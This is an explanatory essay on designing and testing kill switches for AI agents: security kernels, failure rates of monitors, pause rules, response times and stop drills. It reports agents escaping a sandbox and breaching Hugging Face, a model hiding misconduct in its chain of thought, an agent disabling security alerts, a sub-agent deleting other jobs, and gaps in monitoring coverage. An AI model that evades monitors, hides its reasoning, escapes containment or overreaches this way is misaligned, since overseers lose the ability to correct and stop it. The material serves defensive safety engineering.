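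Thorstad describes a newer technique, based on Thornley's work, that trains agents to be neutral between short and long runs. It works in small grid-based games where agents collect coins. In one example, pressing a button gives the agent three more moves and a chance at another coin, but a fully neutral agent presses it only half the time, so it collects fewer coins on average than an ordinary agent. Thorstad notes that the game's designers can make this loss as large as they like.

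In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) considers making shutdown the AI's main goal, an idea he credits partly to earlier writers. The AI sits inside two nested sandboxes, with an off switch in the space between them. The designers make the inner sandbox weak on purpose, so that any AI capable enough to be dangerous can get out and turn itself off. For instance, they might set up a public web page that triggers the shutdown when the AI visits it, so that an AI that gained unrestricted internet access could achieve its main goal at once. A less capable AI can't reach the switch, so it pursues its second goal, the work its owners want.

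Conitzer himself has several doubts about this. The AI might first take drastic steps to ensure its own shutdown, or its designers might overlook a dangerous capability. The company might also respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and restarting the AI, perhaps repeatedly, until it does its job instead of switching itself off, which would defeat the purpose of the safeguard.

An operator can put up a barrier without settling any of this. The invoice agent could pay a fraudster even if it had no stake in its own survival, and a barrier it can't reach would stop the payment either way.

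### Four properties of a check that the agent cannot reach

Computer security already has a name for a small component that guards everything else. Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, describes a security kernel as a relatively small and simple component that guarantees the security of the whole system. Dobrin and Chmiel's version for agents is a separate program that authorises or refuses each consequential action, and anyone can download its code. They argue that a check of this kind needs four properties:

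1. It runs in a separate process. The agent can send it requests but can't change its code, settings or stored data.
2. It decides before the action takes effect, and it sits on the only path to that action.
3. It fails closed. If the kernel is unreachable, or its reply is garbled or wrongly signed, the action doesn't happen. The agent won't start without the kernel, and it stops acting if it loses contact for longer than a set tolerance.
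4. It leaves signed evidence that outsiders can verify. Each authorised action adds an entry to a log, and the operator signs the chain of entries with a key that the kernel doesn't hold.

The second property is the hardest to achieve. Dobrin and Chmiel compared their kernel with agent controls from Galileo and Microsoft, and found that both companies' controls run only when the agent's own software calls them. The comparison comes from a competitor, but the distinction matters because an action that skips the call goes unchecked. Dobrin and Chmiel's kernel can also be bypassed, like any other gateway, if the harness still holds the bank key.

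The operator therefore has to make the kernel's path the only one. An automatic checklist rejects an installation that lacks one of the kernel's gates, and a background program looks for authorised actions that skipped a gate. Both could miss a bank key copied into a forgotten script.

### One payment through the kernel

Suppose the wholesaler has installed the kernel properly and moved the bank key behind it. Its policy allows the invoice agent to pay up to £20,000 to any account in the supplier records. The agent has just entered the fraudster's account number, and the model produces a tool call to pay £18,000.

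The request must pass four gates. The first is at the network's edge, where a web server holds the request until it is authorised. This catches requests that bypass the main application, perhaps through a port left open after testing. The second gate, in the application, is the main point of enforcement. The third is at the payment tool, in case the application is set up wrongly. The fourth is in the software that contacts the kernel. If the kernel has been silent or returning errors, this gate refuses the request at once instead of waiting for another reply.

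The kernel then checks who is asking and compares the request with the policy. If the policy allows the payment, the kernel returns a signed token with an expiry time and a single-use number. Altering the token makes its signature invalid, and the kernel rejects any attempt to use the token a second time. An entry goes into the log, and the payment goes to the bank.

In this case, the kernel authorises the fraud because the payment breaks no rule, and Nvidia's Sentry would have missed it for the same reason. Every gate has worked correctly, but the wholesaler has still lost £18,000 and has a signed record of the payment. The kernel would have refused a payment of £25,000, or an attempt by the agent to raise its own limit.

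A better rule would require a member of the wholesaler's staff to approve the first payment to any new or changed account. But someone has to think of that rule beforehand and then accept the extra work whenever a real supplier changes banks.

### Proofs and trials

Dobrin and Chmiel support their design with mathematical proofs as well as tests. In the first proof, they used Z3, a program that solves logical problems, to show that in a simplified model of the gates, a fail-closed gate can never let a request through despite a refusal or a communication error. This proof holds for the real gates only if the model is accurate, so they also used a tool called Kani to check part of the actual code.

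That part is the last gate's rule for deciding whether to let a request through to the kernel. The decision depends on the gate's state (operating normally, tripped, or testing the connection again after tripping), whether a waiting period has ended, and whether a test request is already under way. The three states and two yes-or-no conditions make twelve combinations, and Kani confirmed that the gate refuses whenever it should.

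Twelve cases are few enough to check by hand, and an ordinary test in the kernel's code already checks them. The proof is still useful because the working software calls the same function that Kani checked. But Dobrin and Chmiel have only tested the parts that sign tokens, apply the policy and keep the log. The proof also assumes the gate's information is correct, and they have not yet confirmed that the gate can still detect under heavy load whether the kernel is reachable.

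In trials, an attacker sent the kernel 6,240 requests to try to obtain or misuse authorisation, for example by forging the operator's approval or reusing an old one, and none succeeded. Of these requests, 6,038 went to the finished kernel over a network connection, and the rest tested the decision code in simpler settings.

They then connected the kernel to a copy of ARYA Labs' own self-modifying AI system and added an adversary built to escape, which attempted 1,000 modifications. The kernel allowed 296 harmless ones and blocked all 704 that targeted the protected core, which included the policy and the kernel itself. When the operator's kill switch was on, the kernel blocked all 300 further attempts, including 91 harmless changes.

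The kernel refused all 704 attempts because the adversary lacked the special approval needed to change the core. The attempts therefore tested one defence repeatedly, whereas a real attacker would look for a way around it. This means they weren't a random sample of the attacks an operator will face. If they had been, having no successes would put the true success rate below about 0.4 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

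The company also tested its own product on its own system, a self-improving "world model" rather than an agent built on a language model. Outsiders can rerun the proofs and many of the smaller tests from the public code, but not the main trial. No outside team has yet tried to break into a live installation. In its trials, the company assumed that the adversary couldn't read the operator's signing key, which is one of the first things a capable attacker would want.

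A perfect score can miss problems, as happened earlier in the kernel's development. When Dobrin and Chmiel rewrote the kernel in another programming language, the old and new versions gave matching output in all 1,000 test cases. After the new version went live, the first daily comparison against the running system found nine differences that their routine checks had missed.

A kernel that blocks everything would also block the cancellation of Friday's payments, so staff need a separate way to cancel them, as they do after a network cut. Rushby concluded that kernels can guarantee that certain "faults of commission" will not occur, meaning that the system will not do particular things it shouldn't. That guarantee doesn't cover things the system should do, such as cancelling a payment.

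### When two checks fail together

An operator who doesn't trust a single check can add a second. If each fails one time in ten when needed, and their failures are independent, both will fail one time in a hundred.

Now suppose a fifth of each check's failures have a cause that disables both. That shared cause occurs with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Each check also fails for its own reasons with probability 0.08, and both do so together with probability 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064. The sum is 0.0264, so both checks fail about 2.6 times in a hundred. In general, if each check fails with probability *p* and a share *β* of the failures are common to both, the probability that both fail is *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

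The same method gives the figures below for checks that each fail one time in ten. For three checks, it assumes that a shared cause disables all three.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both of two checks fail | All of three checks fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| A tenth | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| A fifth | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| Half | 5.3% | 5.0% |

Adding a third check makes it ten times less likely that all the checks fail together, provided their failures have no shared causes. If a fifth of failures are shared, the third check only reduces that chance from 2.6 to 2.1 per cent, and adding more checks will never bring it below 2 per cent. The operator would do better to find and remove the shared cause.

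The kernel's four gates share a single point of failure because they all rely on the same kernel. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that the gates "can lie collectively". If a compromised kernel approved every request, all four would let the requests through. Their answer is the signed log, which lets anyone with the policy, the request and the operator's public key work out what the decision should have been and compare it with what the kernel signed. However, this comparison may happen only after a payment has gone through.

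At the wholesaler, the harness, gateway and log might all run in one cloud account, so a stolen administrator's password would expose all three. A single administrator might write the payment policy, review the alerts and control the kill switch, leaving nobody to review alerts or stop the agent when that person is on holiday. If the wholesaler monitors the agent with a second AI model from the same family, an email that misleads the agent may well mislead the monitor too.

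If every check fails closed, a shared failure such as an outage of the cloud account only interrupts payments. The same outage could be disastrous if the agent runs elsewhere and the wholesaler's only check is a kill switch that staff operate from that account, because they would have no way to stop the agent.

Engineers at chemical plants and refineries have long counted a safeguard as an independent protection layer only if it meets three conditions. It must be able to prevent the accident by itself. It must not depend on whatever started the accident or on any other layer already counted. And engineers must be able to audit it, including by testing it. For example, if a tank's control system and its high-level alarm use the same sensor, a faulty sensor can disable both, so they can't be counted as two independent layers.

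The wholesaler's payment policy fails the second condition. The agent could not reach the kernel, but the policy compares each payment with the supplier records, which the agent changed after reading the fraudulent email. A second program that consulted the same records would also approve the payment, even if it ran in a different cloud account under a different administrator.

A bank rule that delays first payments to new accounts would come closer to an independent layer, since the bank runs it and the agent can't turn it off. The delay only helps if somebody uses it to check the new account details. A clerk could do that by phoning the supplier, as long as the number comes from an old paper invoice and not from the email or the record that the agent has just edited.

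## What should trigger a stop, and how fast must it come?

The wholesaler learned of the £18,000 fraud only because a clerk happened to notice it. An operator who doesn't want to rely on chance has to decide what should trigger a stop, and each kind of trigger can fail in different ways.

### What can set off a stop

The simplest trigger is a fixed limit, such as the wholesaler's circuit breaker, which would trip at £50,000 of payments in an hour. It requires no judgement about what the agent is doing and caps the loss in any hour. But it would have missed this fraud, and it could stop an agent that is working properly at the end of the month, when many invoices fall due. If each agent has its own limit and the invoice agent starts nine sub-agents, the ten of them can send £500,000 in an hour, whereas a limit on the bank account would hold their total to £50,000.

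A list of forbidden actions suits things the agent never has a good reason to do. An invoice agent should never need to raise its own payment limit or create an administrator, so a single attempt justifies a stop, and false alarms should be rare. But the list only covers actions somebody thought to include, and it can't catch harm done through permitted actions, such as paying suppliers.

Software can also learn what an agent normally does and raise an alarm when that changes. This would probably have caught the fraud, if the agent seldom changed a supplier's bank details and then paid the new account within minutes. It would also flag many innocent events, such as a supplier really changing banks or the rush before Christmas. The software has no history to compare a new agent with, and it would miss a mistake that an agent has made since its first day.

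A second AI model can monitor the agent by reading its tool calls and its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. Unlike a spending limit, such a monitor might detect that the new bank details came from an email and that nobody had confirmed them, but the email might also mislead it. The chain of thought isn't always reliable. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report on monitoring at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, explains that if training penalises a model when its chain of thought reveals misconduct, the model may learn to hide the misconduct instead of giving it up. OpenAI has observed this effect, so it leaves a model's reward unchanged when its monitors flag a training sample.

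That leaves people, who often notice a problem only after it has done damage. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the developer's report, describes one such case. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and one of its sub-agents deleted a large number of other jobs. Neither the agent nor its sub-agents were under automated monitoring, and staff found out because the jobs were missing. People can also raise false alarms on purpose, like the stranger in Perez's example who posed as an agent's owner.

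Whatever the trigger, the alarm has to reach someone through a channel the agent can't disable. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this instruction to include notifications from the monitoring system.

### A thousand false alarms a day

Because harmful actions are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it is quite accurate. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are harmful, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. Each day it will raise nine true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so less than 1 per cent of its alarms will be true.

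The alarms still carry a lot of information. An action picked at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful, and a flagged one has a chance of about 1 in 112. In general, if a share *h* of actions is harmful, and the monitor catches a share *c* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the share of alarms that are real is

*hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*).

Raising *c* from 90 to 100 per cent would add one true alarm a day, while halving *f* would remove 500 false ones. The company would have to cut *f* to about 0.0009 per cent, or nine false alarms in a million actions, for half the alarms to be real.

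If staff take half an hour to investigate each of the 1,009 alarms, about 21 investigations will be under way at any time. The company could add a slower, more careful check between the monitor and the staff. If that check forwards 90 per cent of the true alarms and 1 per cent of the false ones, staff will receive about eight true alarms and ten false ones a day, which a small team could handle. The company would then catch 81 per cent of harmful actions instead of 90, because the second check would dismiss some true alarms. If both checks tend to make the same mistakes, the second may also dismiss fewer false alarms than this.

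### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after agents in its internal tests broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. The new system also puts cheap checks first and careful ones later, as OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a blog post of 18 August:

1. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the fragments of text that a model produces one at a time) and pass on anything that looks worrying.
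2. Automated investigators, which use more computing power, examine the agent's tool actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system bringing the activity to light. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
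4. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under the last step, staff can keep the agent running only if they prove that it isn't doing harm. This seems right because the agent works faster than people can investigate.

OpenAI's later post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), specifies that the time for deciding starts when staff are paged. An alert could therefore take half an hour to go out, and staff could take another half-hour to decide, in addition to any time that passes before the classifiers detect something.

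The rule also depended on people to stop the run. OpenAI wrote that the teams "are expected to pause the activity". The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* made the stop sound automatic by reporting that a run stops if staff can't clear the flag in time. If everyone on call had slept through the page, an expiring lease would have stopped the agent, but nothing in OpenAI's August description would have.

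The system's coverage depended on the model. From August, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which a model used tools. For Astra, a stronger, then-unreleased model, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools for any purpose, after concluding on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. Coverage had been the weak point in July, when OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors but didn't run them on the evaluations from which the agents escaped.

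OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent of the compute used for the inference it monitors (running a model, as opposed to training it), although this varies a good deal between workloads. A spokesperson said that OpenAI wouldn't pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web, but the company didn't disclose what share of its computing it monitors. If it monitored half of its inference, the extra compute would equal about a tenth of its total inference compute.

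### What an agent can do in an hour

An hour is a short time to investigate an alert and decide what to do, but agents can take many actions in that time. An agent that acts every two seconds takes 1,800 actions in an hour, and 700 such agents take 1.26 million. In general, *n* agents that each act once every *i* seconds take *nT*/*i* actions in *T* seconds.

Most of those actions may be harmless, such as opening files. But even the hour is only part of the stop time, which runs from the first harmful act to the last effect the agent causes. Stop time includes the delay before the monitor notices anything, the time needed to carry out the stop, and any time that effects continue afterwards. For the wholesaler, it could extend to Friday's payments, however quickly staff end the run.

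Faster staff would shorten only the time taken to decide on a stop. To shorten the rest of the delay, the operator needs faster detection, a faster switch or a rule that stops the agent without waiting for anyone.

### Progress since September

OpenAI wrote in its 26 August post that its end goal was "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". OpenAI says that by late November it had improved each stage and automated at least one kind of stop.

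Detection has become faster. OpenAI's highest-priority alerts usually reach staff within 15 minutes, according to Diario TI's report on the company's 29 October post, *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). In one case in September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

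OpenAI has also changed which checks it runs. The classifiers still flag a lot of harmless traffic so that they miss as little as possible, but OpenAI now also sends the next check a random 5 per cent of the traffic they clear, to look for missed cases and estimate how many there are. If the next check found two real cases in that sample, the classifiers would have missed about 40 in total. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the most advanced training runs and the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, now skip the classifiers and go straight to an AI reviewer. The reviewer checks this work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. A turn can be long, so OpenAI is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart.

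False alarms still limit when OpenAI can page its staff. According to Diario TI, only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour. Alerts from most other work page staff only during office hours, and OpenAI has switched off paging for internal Codex traffic. If office hours ended at 6 p.m. on Friday and resumed at 9 a.m. on Monday, an alert could wait 63 hours, during which an agent acting every two seconds could take 113,400 actions. OpenAI said in October that it was working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes, which would automate August's instruction.

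On 9 November, OpenAI's newsroom page *Safety* listed "Control Room", which the company calls a way to track and stop AI workloads. Control Room prevents further model output from a research workload within 35 seconds of receiving a stop order, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI built it into the systems that run the models, so it doesn't rely on each research project having its own shutdown mechanism. The 35-second figure applies only to model output, not to tool calls already in progress.

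OpenAI has also automated the decision for at least one event. It now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection, and if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically, 日本時事新聞 reported on 22 November in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This is the easiest kind of stop to automate, because a model in that environment never has a good reason to be online. It is much harder to automate a stop for an agent that is allowed internet access but misuses it.

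The table shows how many actions agents could take under different arrangements, at one action every two seconds. The times start when the monitoring system detects the activity. The first two rows exclude the time needed to carry out the stop.

| Arrangement | Time | One agent | 700 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert after 30 minutes, human decision after another 30 | 60 minutes | 1,800 | 1.26 million |
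| Alert after 15 minutes, human decision after another 30 | 45 minutes | 1,350 | 945,000 |
| Alert after 15 minutes, then an automatic stop in 35 seconds | 15 minutes 35 seconds | 467 | About 327,000 |
| Automatic stop in 35 seconds with no wait for an alert | 35 seconds | 17 | About 12,000 |

Automating the decision saves more time here than speeding up the alert. Even in the last row, 700 agents take about 12,000 actions before they stop, and one of those actions might be a payment that empties the account.

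### How much do the monitors catch?

A fast alarm helps only with harm that the monitor detects, and outsiders have little evidence of how much it detects. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's October post gives no numerical detection rates. OpenAI did replay the July incident with its current monitors, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. That result is encouraging, but nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of it. OpenAI had also used its investigation of the incident to improve the monitors' detection of exactly this behaviour, so the replay is little evidence of how well they would detect a new kind of incident.

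Researchers at METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring as it was before the expansion. They found that about 10 per cent of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor between May and July may have gone unreviewed. They also found other weaknesses, most of which OpenAI says it has fixed. The exercise was a pilot, and OpenAI could remove information it considered confidential from the published summary.

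GovAI, a research organisation, studies AI governance. Its paper *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that companies publish the share of model outputs they monitor, the share of simulated attacks that the system sends to human reviewers, the share of those that the reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. OpenAI had earlier claimed that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. The paper gives little weight to this claim because employees may notice only the obvious cases.

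ai.rud.is gives detailed figures on the coverage of Anthropic's monitoring, but none on the share of attacks that the monitors catch. The monitoring is offline, so it examines records after the agent has acted. As of the August report, one monitor read every output with extended reasoning from common agent harnesses. A second monitor, which also saw the instructions behind each output, sampled 25 per cent of high-impact tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic that used tools, and 0.02 per cent of everything else. A filter then removed false positives and sent about 50 cases a week to human reviewers.

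Sampling limits how many harmful actions a monitor can catch. If agents take ten harmful actions a day, and a monitor samples 0.2 per cent of their traffic and recognises 90 per cent of the harmful actions it reads, it will catch 0.18 per cent of them, or about one every eight weeks. According to ai.rud.is, the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2 per cent. The office of US Representative Casar wrote to Anthropic that, by the company's own account, its earliest incident, in April 2026, had gone undetected for roughly three months.

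Anthropic later said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that offline monitoring now covered most other internal use of its frontier agents. The company had also added a new classifier to its higher-risk training environments.

Outside testing of Anthropic's system has been partial too. A METR employee spent three weeks early in 2026 looking for weaknesses in it and found several new ones, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, includes a correction that its red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) had covered only one key component of the monitoring system. Testing one component may reveal little about the rest, since even if it caught 95 per cent of attacks, a later filter could discard half of those detections.

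### Throttle, pause or end

An automatic stop is fast, but it acts on every false alarm. With the monitor in the earlier example, it would wrongly halt about 1,000 agents a day. An attacker could also easily disrupt the business by sending the invoice agent a suspicious email every morning to trigger a stop. Having a person decide avoids many of these needless stops but takes longer. Which is better depends on how likely the alarm is to be real and how much harm the stop itself would do.

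Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *L* the loss that an immediate stop would prevent, and *C* the cost of stopping an agent on a false alarm. Stopping at once is worthwhile if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. With nine true alarms for every 1,000 false ones, *L* has to be more than 111 times *C*.

Suppose slowing an agent down needlessly costs £2, pausing it costs £20, and ending it costs £500, because staff have to reconcile half-finished payments and set it up again. On the alarm alone, slowing the agent down is worthwhile if it would prevent a loss of at least about £220, pausing it if it would prevent at least about £2,200, and ending it only if it would prevent more than £55,000. The alarm therefore justifies pausing the agent to save £18,000, but not ending it. If a careful check then shows that the alarm has a 50% chance of being real, ending the agent is worthwhile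 if it would prevent a loss of more than £500.

This is a good reason to respond in tiers. A weak alarm might throttle the agent from 1,800 actions an hour to 60. A stronger alarm would pause the agent and suspend its credentials, so that it can't act through a sub-agent while somebody investigates. Staff would shut the agent down once they had good evidence of a problem. For a few unmistakable events, such as an attempt to switch off the monitor, the system could shut the agent down immediately without asking anyone.

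Throttling helps only when the harm builds up over many actions. It works for a sub-agent that is altering one supplier record after another, but it would not have stopped the £18,000 payment, which went out in one transaction. A pause also has to leave things in a safe state.

OpenAI already uses an automatic pause for some of its customers. Diario TI reports that a version of its monitoring system watches how models above its critical cyber threshold use tools, and can pause the conversation. The system covers only some of the requests that customers' software sends to OpenAI. It doesn't routinely refer cases to OpenAI's reviewers, but business customers can have the alerts sent to their own systems. If the wholesaler's agent ran on such a model, the wholesaler would have to assign someone to answer the alerts, including on weekends.

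### Actions that no later stop can catch

Some harm is done before anyone can stop the agent. If a payment becomes irreversible ten seconds after the agent sends it, a stop that takes 35 seconds is too late. For each of an agent's tools, an operator can compare how long an action can still be undone with how long a stop would realistically take. If the stop takes longer, someone has to approve the action first.

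Under this test, the invoice agent needs approval before the first payment to a new or changed account. Other agents might need approval before they delete data that has no tested backup, publish anything, or send confidential files outside the company. Agents should also need approval for any action that weakens later stops, such as issuing new credentials or changing the alert settings. The invoice agent can safely draft emails and match invoices to purchase orders without approval, since staff have time to correct mistakes.

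The same reasoning can apply to a whole training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

An approval rule works best when it is narrow, provided it covers the actions that can't be undone. If the agent makes 200 payments a day and a clerk has to approve each one, nearly all of them will be genuine, and the clerk will soon be clicking "approve" without reading. If the clerk has to approve only payments to new or changed accounts, and there are three of those a day, the clerk has time to phone the suppliers.

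Where approval would take too long, the operator can sometimes delay the action instead. If the bank holds first payments to new accounts for 24 hours, the wholesaler can still cancel one the next morning, so an alert that takes half an hour and a decision that takes another half hour are quick enough. An email system can hold outgoing messages for a few minutes, and a database can keep deleted records for a month. The supplier waits an extra day for its first payment, which is usually a minor inconvenience, but such delays don't work for an agent that must respond within seconds.

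## How is a kill switch specified and tested?

By now the wholesaler has a gateway in front of the bank, short leases on the agent's credentials and a rule for when to pause it. Its staff still can't tell whether these work as a kill switch, because nobody has written down what a stop must achieve. "It stops the agent" is too vague to test, since a run that ended at 10:04 but left Friday's payments in the queue would meet that requirement.

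### A specification for the invoice agent

A usable specification covers seven things, with numbers where possible. The wholesaler might choose these:

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Scope | The stop covers the invoice agent, every sub-agent it has started, the triggers for new runs, its scheduled payments, and its credentials for the mailbox, the accounts and the bank. The agent that reorders stock keeps running. |
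| Maximum stop time | 60 minutes from the first harmful act to the last effect: 30 to detect the problem, 15 to decide and 15 to carry out the stop. |
| Safe state | No half-entered payments, no scheduled payment that a person hasn't confirmed, locks on every supplier record the agent changed that day, no working credentials, and staff ready to pay urgent bills by hand. |
| Who may trigger it | Anyone in the accounts team may pause the agent. The finance manager or the engineer on call may end it. If nobody answers an alarm within 15 minutes, the agent pauses automatically. |
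| If the check fails | A gateway that can't reach the payment policy or the log refuses every payment. |
| Records | A log, which the agent can't edit, of each tool call, each sub-agent and its parent, each credential, and the time and author of each stop command. |
| Restart condition | Staff have found the cause, corrected the supplier records, removed the fraudulent email from the agent's memory and issued new credentials. The finance manager and an engineer both agree in writing. |

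The hour is based on the assumption that the bank holds first payments to new accounts for 24 hours. The 15 minutes for carrying out the stop match the length of the lease, so a credential that staff overlook still expires in time.

Letting a clerk pause the agent but not end it resembles a California rule for oil refineries that Perez describes. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. The wholesaler can go further and let the clerk act alone, since a needless pause does little harm. The pause command should come through a staff login, because anyone can email the agent.

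The records determine how precise a stop can be. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposal for testing agents safely, includes a shutdown controller that uses records to find and cancel related work, disable schedules and revoke access. If the records are incomplete, the controller may have to interrupt unrelated tasks too, so the invoice agent's sub-agents also need entries.

Credentials are the hardest part to keep complete because several organisations issue them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contractual scheme in which revoking an agent's authority also voids every credential derived from that authority, including its sub-agents' credentials. Other companies' systems would then refuse the agent even if it was still running. Staff would not have to search for forgotten keys, but this would work only with banks and suppliers that had joined the scheme, and only once the revocation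 had reached them or the credential had expired.

### What six national agencies ask for

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies cover many of the same points in their joint guidance. They want people to be able to monitor and interrupt an agent during a task, and they want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default. They recommend credentials that expire when the job is done, logs that agents can't write to, and human review of any request to delete those logs. They also recommend that operators keep a registry of agents, periodically compare it with the agents running, and deny access to any agent or key not listed. The registry would help a great deal with scope, since staff can't deliberately stop a sub-agent they don't know exists.

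The agencies set no maximum time for stopping an agent and no conditions for restarting it, and they don't describe a stop drill. Their closest advice is to test procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent, and to test incident response plans "regularly". An operator could follow this advice and still take two days to stop an agent. The agencies could have asked each operator to set its own time limit, since no single limit would suit both an agent that handles invoices and one that trades shares.

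They are stricter than the wholesaler in one respect, because they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that can pay money out of the company's bank account probably doesn't meet that condition, however good its kill switch is.

### Why an unused switch breaks

A kill switch is more likely than a payment limit to break unnoticed, because a payment limit runs on every payment, while a kill switch might sit unused for a year as the software around it changes. Kelly gives three plausible examples in *AI Agent Kill Switches*, a blog post for the software vendor Waxell. The system for renewing tokens could change, so that the command to revoke them returns an error nobody reads. An upgrade could change how sub-agents register, so that the stop no longer finds them. The agent could also move to a hosting service where the command to terminate is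 only advisory. In each case the agent keeps working normally, so nobody has a reason to check the switch.

Permissions change too. In the agencies' procurement example, the firm reviewed its agent's permissions only at first deployment. If the wholesaler later gave the invoice agent access to a second bank account, a stop designed for the first account would not block access to the second. The agencies recommend logging every change of identity or privilege and auditing the log regularly.

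An attacker may also sabotage a safety device. Perez recounts that in 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, designed to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered the malware only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

Kelly advises preferring a stop that normal operation exercises, such as a regular signal without which the agent shuts down. A lease works in much the same way, and everyone notices if the renewal service breaks. But successful renewals don't show that an expired lease would stop the agent. If an update to the accounting system turned off its check of expiry times, the agent would carry on as usual and nobody would notice. The wholesaler can test for this automatically by presenting an expired token every day and confirming that the system rejects it.

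### How often to test it

Some safety devices, such as emergency shutdown valves, sit idle until needed. If such a device develops faults *λ* times a year and is tested every *T* years, engineers' standard estimate of the average chance that it fails when needed is about *λT*/2. The product is halved because a fault can occur at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval.

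Suppose the wholesaler's kill switch breaks once every five years. With yearly tests, each fault lasts six months on average, so the switch is out of order for 6 months in every 60, or 10 per cent of the time. With monthly tests, it is out of order for half a month in every 60, or about 0.8 per cent of the time.

One fault in five years seems optimistic for software that changes every week. At two faults a year, monthly tests would leave the switch broken about 8 per cent of the time and weekly tests about 2 per cent. (The shortcut works only when *λT* is well below one. For yearly tests at this rate it gives 100 per cent, while the full formula, 1 − (1 − e^(−*λT*))/(*λT*), gives 57 per cent.)

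The estimate also assumes that each test finds every fault and that staff repair it immediately. Suppose a quick monthly test finds four-fifths of the faults, and only a full yearly drill finds the rest, such as a bank key that staff can't revoke. At 0.2 faults a year, the chance of failure is then 0.8 × 0.83 + 0.2 × 10, or about 2.7 per cent. Three-quarters of that comes from the faults that the monthly test misses. Adding a check of the bank key to the monthly test would therefore help much more than running the same test every week.

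The formula also wrongly assumes that emergencies come at random times. An upgrade that gives the agent a new tool can cause an accident and break the kill switch on the same day. Staff should therefore test the switch after every significant change to the agent, its permissions or its hosting, as well as on a fixed schedule.

### A stop drill, step by step

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a "stand-down drill", which checks that an agent told to stop has stopped acting and can no longer reach any systems. It recommends running the drill while agents work as a team, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do together. In July, for example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face after finding a way to exchange messages.

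A full drill at the wholesaler might run as follows, using a test supplier whose bank account belongs to the wholesaler:

1. **List what the agent has.** An engineer writes down every credential, trigger, schedule and sub-agent in the records, then compares the list with what is actually running.
2. **Give it realistic work.** The agent receives enough invoices to start two sub-agents. It schedules a payment for Friday, leaves another half finished, and passes information to the agent that reorders stock.
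3. **Plant the problem.** A fraudulent-looking email changes the test supplier's bank details. The clock starts when the agent acts on it, which may be well before anyone raises an alarm.
4. **Stop the agent.** Whoever is on duty uses the real switch, without help from the people who built it. An observer notes when each part takes effect.
5. **Look for activity.** Someone who took no part in the stop checks the logs of the bank, the mailbox and the accounting system until the longest lease has expired. The agent's own dashboard doesn't count as evidence.
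6. **Try the old credentials.** The engineer uses every key and token on the list from another machine, including the tokens that can obtain new tokens. All of them should fail.
7. **Try to wake the agent.** The engineer sends an ordinary invoice, restarts the server and reconnects the network. No new run should begin.
8. **Clear the queue.** Staff confirm that Friday's payment won't go out, find out whether the bank received the half-finished one, and check what the reordering agent did with the information it was given.
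9. **Restart.** Staff first try to restart the agent with one condition unmet, and the system should refuse. They then meet the condition, restart the agent and make sure it doesn't pay the half-finished invoice twice.

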